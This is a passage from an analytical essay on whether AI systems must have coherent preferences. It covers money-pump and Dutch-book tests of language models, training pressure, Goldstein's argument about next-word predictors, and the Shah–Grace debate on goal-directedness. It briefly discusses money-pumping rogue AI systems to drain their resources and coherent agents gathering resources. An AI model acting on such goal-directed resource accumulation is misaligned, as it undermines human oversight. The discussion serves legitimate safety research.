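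GPT-3.5 did very well by this measure in a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, averaging above 0.997 out of 1 across choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Andrews cautions that the test involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, and that a harder test might reveal more violations.

His third test asks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function together explain a model's purchases, assuming that it doesn't like risk. Suppose heads tickets cost 60 cents and tails tickets 30 cents, and the model buys three heads and two tails. Such an agent would pay double for the extra heads ticket only if it thought heads at least twice as likely as tails. Later both kinds cost 50 cents, and the model buys two heads and five tails, which it would do only if it thought tails at least as likely as heads. The two purchases pass the test for preferences, since some utility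 function over bundles of tickets fits them, but no single belief about the coin explains both.

Andrews runs no experiments in this paper, so it doesn't show how often current models would fail. He believes nobody has yet applied a test of the third kind to a language model. He also warns that a model with terrible beliefs and goals could pass every test.

### From a possible pump to an actual loss

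The studies differ in the models they tested as well as in how far their evidence goes.

| Study | Models | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o | Few violations among random outcomes, and fewer in larger models |
| Chadwick and colleagues, as Andrews describes them | Language models that he doesn't name | Possible Dutch books and money pumps |
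| Tak and colleagues | Qwen3, Olmo-3, Llama 3.1 | Violations, with prices that suggest a possible pump |
| Ajayi and colleagues | 16 configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Violations, including some cycles |
| Andrews and Sarkar | 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | Possible Dutch books, with their exact profit |
| Dragonevskiy | Models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | Possible Dutch books |

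Andrews and Sarkar say that their profits measure incoherence and are not money anyone could collect, because nobody can trade on the forecasts. To demonstrate an actual loss, an experimenter would have to give a model something to lose, make the offers one by one, and let it refuse. Chu and Chu's subjects lost money in trades they could not refuse, and a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot refuse either.

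The result could also depend on whether the offers came in one conversation or several. A model that sees the whole series can look ahead, or follow Thornley's policy and refuse anything worse than what it has already turned down. It could do neither if each offer came in a new session, unless someone kept a record for it. Since GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when it saw all 14 questions together, a trader would probably do better to make each offer in a separate conversation.

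## Whether training removes exploitable preferences

After training, the language models in these studies gave answers that a trader could exploit, at least in theory. According to the coherence argument, more capable systems won't give such answers. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* borrows an example from Omohundro to explain why. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. These preferences waste time even if nobody exploits them, so a capable system that valued its time would have a reason to change them.

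Yudkowsky also adapts a dilemma from a psychology experiment of 2000. In his version, a hospital administrator has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If he pays for the transplant instead of ten dialysis machines, he saves one life with money that could have saved 30. To avoid this kind of waste, he has to spend roughly as if each life had the same price, even if he would never put a price on a life. More generally, an agent that is good at getting what it wants misses few such improvements, so an observer can describe it as maximising something.

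This inference runs together three claims:

- The agent ought to be coherent.
- Training will make it coherent.
- Once coherent, it will pursue goals in the world.

None of these claims follows from the one before. A program can stay irrational for as long as it runs, or be perfectly consistent about something trivial. Gustafsson defends the claim about what an agent ought to do, while people who worry about powerful AI need the two predictions. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) is about systems at least as cognitively capable as people, and Harris reports that Bales denies even that such systems will avoid exploitation.

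### The cost of a rare loop

A rough calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how little a pump may matter in training.

Take the agent that ignores small differences between Tversky's gambles. One trip round the loop lowers its chance of winning $4.00 from 110/240 to 109/240. Suppose this loop comes up in one training episode in 10,000, and the agent's reward is 1 if it wins the prize and 0 if it doesn't. The average loss per episode is

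1/240 × 1/10,000 = 1/2,400,000,

or about 4 ten-millionths of the prize.

Random variation makes a loss this small very hard to detect. When the chance of winning is near one half, the result of a single episode typically differs from the expected value by about 0.5, and the average over n episodes differs from it by about 0.5/√n. If a loss of size d must be twice that error to be detectable, the trainer needs about 1/d² episodes.

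| What the trainer compares | Loss | Episodes needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All episodes, with the loop in one of every 10,000 | 1/2,400,000 | 5.8 trillion |
| Only the episodes that contain the loop | 1/240 | 57,600, out of 576 million in total |
| Episodes in which an adversary always runs the loop once | 1/240 | 57,600 |
| Episodes in which an adversary runs it 29 times | 29/240 | about 70 |

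Training algorithms make small adjustments rather than testing hypotheses like this, but the same luck adds noise to those adjustments. A trainer could avoid the luck by scoring the agent on the odds of its final ticket instead of drawing a winner. The improvement would still be worth only 4 ten-millionths on average, and almost any other change to the agent would be worth more.

This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it treats the loop as an isolated fault. Training changes general habits, and the habit behind this loop also loses money in ordinary choices. For example, the agent prefers gamble a to gamble b, although b pays 12.5 cents more on average, whereas the loop costs it 1.7 cents. If a choice like this came up in one episode in a hundred, and the trainer scored the agent on money won, the habit would cost 750 times as much in total in these choices as in the loop. Training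 would probably remove the cycle long before any trader had completed it.

In that case the agent becomes coherent because the trainer scored it with a single number. Training doesn't push preferences that don't affect the score toward coherence. Suppose an agent has cyclic preferences between Rome, Lisbon and Oslo, and its trainer gives it 1 point for a week in any of them. Training will discourage it from accepting a 39% ticket in place of a 40% one. But it can keep swapping one 40% ticket for another forever without lowering its expected score, so its cyclic preferences remain even after it stops making trades that lose points.

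### When someone looks for the loop

If an adversarial trader finds the loop and runs it 29 times in every episode, the average loss is 29/240 of the prize, which is 290,000 times the earlier estimate. A developer could set up such a trader deliberately. Andrews and Sarkar's program automatically finds the most profitable bets against a model, and Andrews suggests using exploitability scores of this kind as a training penalty. Similarly, in experiments on people, Chu and Chu's subjects learned quickly from forced losing trades, while Loomes and colleagues' subjects learned almost nothing from ordinary trading.

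But penalizing an agent for losing doesn't necessarily make its preferences coherent. The agent could stop losing to the trader by dropping its cyclic preferences, but it could also keep a record of what it has turned down and refuse anything worse, or learn to recognize pumps and refuse the trades. All three strategies would earn the same reward, but only the first makes the agent's preferences transitive. To find out which strategy an agent had learned, developers would need to test it on loops unlike those in its training.

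It is also unclear who would run pumps against a system already in use. Traders in financial markets would if they could profit, and suppliers might learn which sequence of offers a company's purchasing software accepts. But they would have no reason to exploit inconsistencies that don't make them money, so an agent could become very careful about prices while its preferences about holidays, essays or patients stayed as inconsistent as before.

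The economists David Laibson and Leeat Yariv have argued that competition among exploiters can protect the people they would exploit. In the case of the threshold agent, a trader with no rivals ends the loop with a 109/240 ticket and keeps the difference. A rival who offered 109.5/240 would still make a profit, and the agent would take the better ticket. Further rivals would push the offer back towards 110/240, so the agent would lose almost nothing by going round the loop.

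This protection weakens the case for expecting coherence. If competition removes the loss, it also removes the pressure the loss would have put on the agent, so the cycle can survive indefinitely in a busy market. But the protection depends on the agent hearing rival offers, and a company's chatbot alone with one customer hears only that customer's. Competition also can't recover real waste. Rival taxi firms may lower the fare from San Francisco to Berkeley, but the traveller still spends the time in the car.

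### Whether an agent would correct itself

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, lists three ways the possibility of loss could make agents more coherent. The agent may reform its own preferences, the process that produces it may favour coherent agents, or coherent agents may beat incoherent ones in competition. The discussion so far has covered the last two. A very capable system would differ most from today's systems with respect to the first.

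AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace is the primary author, sets out roughly what self-correction would take:

- The agent can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of a loss is large enough for the agent to give the problem priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates it to become coherent.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

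A language model that answers each question in a new conversation cannot detect inconsistencies among its answers, because each conversation contains only one of them. The threshold agent could detect its cycle by comparing all ten pairs of gambles. Whether it should then remove the cycle depends on how often it expects to meet a trader who could exploit it.

On the condition about motivation, Grace says it isn't clear to her that a genuinely incoherent creature should want to reform by its own lights, and she leaves the question open. After one loop, the threshold agent has gone from a 110/240 chance of $4.00 to a 109/240 chance, which it considers worse when it compares the two directly. But it got there by five swaps, and it preferred each new ticket to the one it gave up. It should regret the loop if it trusts the direct comparison, but see the 109/240 ticket as an improvement if it trusts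 the five comparisons behind the swaps. AI Impacts makes the same point about money, noting that an agent could infer that losing money is good, since the loss is equivalent to a set of exchanges that are each good.

Most people would say that the comparison between 110/240 and 109/240 is the obvious one to keep, because more of a good thing is better, but an agent with a cycle may think another preference matters more. To break the cycle, the threshold agent also has to give up at least one of its preferences, and if it never meets a trader, it will have gained nothing by doing so.

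A trainer has no such difficulty, because the trainer's score determines which comparisons count. In one of Grace's examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys one for $15 on a Tuesday, when it values red balls more. The AI is perfectly consistent, but you would still want to change it because the two of you together have wasted money. This pushes the AI to agree with its owner, which would make it more coherent only to the extent that the owner is coherent.

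Human beings are the best evidence that the pressure towards coherence can be weak. Grace points out that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She doesn't think this settles much about machines, because computers have quickly acquired abilities that took people far longer, and reform may be easy for a system that can edit itself. People may also have faced pressures against coherence, since some hypocrisy can benefit a social animal. AI Impacts concludes that there is generally some incentive towards coherence, but that for all anyone knows it is often too weak to matter.

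### Goldstein's argument about next-word predictors

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that no amount of training would stop large language models from being exploitable, because the way they produce answers guarantees that they are. The argument rests on four assumptions.

1. The model gives each possible next word a probability. The program around it then prints either the likeliest word or one drawn at random according to those probabilities.
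2. The probabilities are "semantically coherent", which means that they follow from what the sentences mean. For example, "yes" is as likely after "Is A true?" as "no" is after "Is A not true?".
3. The model spreads its probability over several possible answers about what is likely or what it prefers.
4. Each question comes in a separate conversation.

Suppose the model's answers about three options reflect these rankings:

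| Ranking, best first | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

When the model is asked to choose between A and B, it gives A a probability of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, because A is above B in the first and third rankings. Likewise, it gives B 0.6 against C, and C 0.6 against A. If the program always prints the most likely answer, the model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Every ranking in the table is transitive, but the most likely answers form a cycle, just as a committee's majority votes can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent.

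Regenwetter and colleagues' test shows what has gone wrong. If the program draws its answers at random, then P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) = 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is within the limit of 1 for a mixture of transitive rankings. If it always prints the likeliest answer, the sum is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Picking the likeliest answer turns ordinary indecision into a fixed cycle. (Tak and colleagues took only the likeliest answers in their questionnaire, so some of the violations they counted could have arisen this way.)

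Goldstein builds a Dutch book from the same idea. The model is unsure which of three sets of odds is right for two events that can't both happen:

| Probability that these odds are right | A | B | A or B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model gives the most likely answer to each question, which is 30% for A and 40% for B. For "A or B" it gives 30%, because two of the three rows have that answer and their combined probability is 0.6. A trader can sell the model a ticket that pays $100 if A happens for $30 and a similar ticket on B for $40, then buy a ticket on "A or B" from it for $30. The payouts cancel, so the model loses $40. A person in the same position would average the three rows, weighted by their probabilities. That gives 21% for A and 25% for B, which add up to the 46% it gives for "A or B".

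The cycle and the Dutch book are both sound as examples. Whether every language model must behave like this depends mainly on the third assumption. If one ranking has more than half of the probability, the most likely answer to every question agrees with that ranking, and no cycle can arise. Goldstein replies that training works against such confidence, because the text that models learn to predict is full of disagreement and the training method penalises extreme predictions.

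That reply fits a model trained only to predict text. Chatbots are then trained further on which answers people prefer. Goldstein sets this aside because the model still chooses its words by their probabilities, but the further training can greatly change how widely those probabilities are spread. GPT-OSS-120B repeated itself exactly in 95% of cases, so its probabilities don't seem to be spread widely across rival answers. Andrews and Sarkar could still construct Dutch books against it, mostly because its answers depended on how they put the question, which violates Goldstein's second assumption. Real models may well be exploitable for a different reason from the one he gives.

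The design of a language model allows it to work out the averages of 21%, 25% and 46% internally and then put nearly all its probability on those answers. Goldstein replies that next-word training discourages this. The "never" in his title therefore depends on how developers train models, which they can change.

He thinks random drawing makes matters worse, since a model with any two rankings could follow one for A against B and B against C, and the other for A against C. This is slightly too strong, because no cycle of three can occur if the two rankings differ only in the order of A and B. C is then either above both of them in each ranking or below both in each. But a trader could still exploit the model without such a cycle, by charging it to swap A for B in one conversation and B for A in another.

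### Models that reason or keep records

Goldstein's assumption about separate conversations matters most for current systems. He accepts that there is no barrier in principle to coherence once a model has access to its earlier answers. After giving A a probability of 30% and B a probability of 40%, a model that can apply the rules of probability has only one sensible answer for "A or B". He compares such a model to a resolute chooser, who picks A over B and B over C and then sticks to A when offered C. On this view, each conversation produces a separate agent, which may be coherent even though the underlying model isn't.

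Reasoning before answering has a similar effect within a single question, because the model's written reasoning becomes part of the text it continues. If it has just calculated that gamble b pays $1.58 on average and gamble a pays $1.46, it will almost certainly choose b. The same is true in every other conversation where it makes that calculation, so its answers about Tversky's gambles can be transitive without any memory of earlier answers.

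No calculation can show whether Rome is better than Lisbon, so a model may reason its way to Rome in one conversation and to Lisbon in the next, with good arguments both times. Reasoning therefore protects a model when there is a standard method that it reliably follows, but protects it much less when the answer is a matter of taste. This may be part of why reasoning helped some of the models in Ajayi and colleagues' study a great deal and others hardly at all.

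A record of past trades also helps protect the model in matters of taste. If the model saves each trade to a file and reads the file before it considers the next offer, it can follow Thornley's policy and refuse anything worse than what it has given up. Goldstein's argument doesn't apply to this system, because its questions no longer come in separate conversations. To exploit the model, the trader has to find a copy without the file or persuade the model not to read it.

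This also limits the use Goldstein hopes to make of his result. He suggests that people could money-pump rogue AI systems to take away their resources, and that models with short conversations may be safer because they have less chance to settle on stable preferences. But a system that could build up resources on its own would probably need to keep track of what it owned, and it would see from those records that it was trading in circles.

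### Behaviour that fits any utility function

Suppose training does make a system coherent. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that this tells us nothing about what it will do, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

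The agent gets 1 at every step by doing what it does anyway, and no other behaviour can score higher per step. (If an action can end the episode, the function needs a small correction. An agent whose real behaviour ends a game after two steps scores 2. By breaking the pattern once to keep the game going, and then behaving as usual for eight more steps, it would score 9. Giving 0 for everything after the first departure solves this.)

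Under such a function, the threshold agent wanted exactly those five swaps and lost nothing by making them. Similarly, a model that always picks the first option on a list fully satisfies a preference for picking the first option. In her reply to Shah, Grace illustrates his point with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline could describe this as a money pump, even though the traveller simply wanted to spend time in Paris.

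Gustafsson blocks this move by counting two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could care about the difference. His rule applies to the claim about what agents ought to do, but someone predicting what a machine will do can't assume that it cares only about things a rational agent could care about.

Grace mentions that Richard Ngo, another writer on AI safety, agrees with Shah. The axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, over lotteries with known odds, and trouble arises when they are applied to what a system does over time. One way to apply them is to say that the agent ranks states of the world, where a state is a snapshot at one instant. This makes Omohundro's traveller incoherent, but also the mother with one treat and two children, who cares whether Abbie got the treat after a fair toss, since no snapshot of Abbie eating it records the toss. The other way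 is to say that the agent ranks whole histories. The mother is then coherent, but so is everyone else, including the traveller, who may enjoy round trips by taxi. Even ranking snapshots rules out no behaviour unless one also assumes that the agent isn't indifferent between all of them.

A reasonable middle course is to treat two histories as the same outcome whenever the training process would score them alike. A developer's score is unlikely to depend on which random pattern a robot twitches in. The robot then can't count as maximising utility merely because it produced its own pattern, so the claim that training makes agents coherent is no longer trivial. But the claim is now about whatever the training process measures, and anyone who wants to use it to predict the system's behaviour has to know what that is.

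### From coherence to goals

Grace agrees with Shah that coherence never rules out any behaviour completely, but she thinks people draw too much from this. Coherence could still make some behaviour more likely than others, and a prediction needs only probabilities. She also denies that an agent is coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits what it did. In her view, coherence depends on whether the agent's behaviour fits the preferences it really has.

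In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes. An observer could suppose that the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it was trying to get a good membership and save money, and weighted those aims differently in each decision, it has a reason to change, and will buy different things once it does.

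The weak point in this reply is the idea of preferences that exist apart from behaviour. Grace compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but only the second is likely to move when the argument ends. The comparison makes the idea clear when the preferences belong to two people. For a single system, Grace admits that she isn't sure when something inside it should count as a preference, and she relies on whether it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Her test therefore still depends on behaviour, although over many situations instead of one.

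She then argues that agents which become more coherent will usually also become more goal-directed, meaning roughly that they will look goal-directed to an ordinary observer, for example by acting similarly in similar situations and gathering resources. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a figure like twelve. It is very unlikely to start caring about one particular sequence of red and blue. It will also waste less effort. A company that goes through three chief executives with different plans spends much of its effort undoing its own work, and it would get further with any one of them. So an agent that becomes more coherent will probably want much the same things as before and be better at getting them.

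This is plausible for an agent that already cares, in a confused way, about results in the world. Grace offers her steps as hypotheses and says the argument doesn't obviously apply to a creature with nothing like preferences. Take the model that always picks the first option. It gives up a percentage point whenever a trader puts the worse ticket first, but that is a loss only if the model, or someone training it, cares about winning the trip. If its developer scores it on trips won, training will give it something like a goal, but the choice of score would do that even without the money pump argument.
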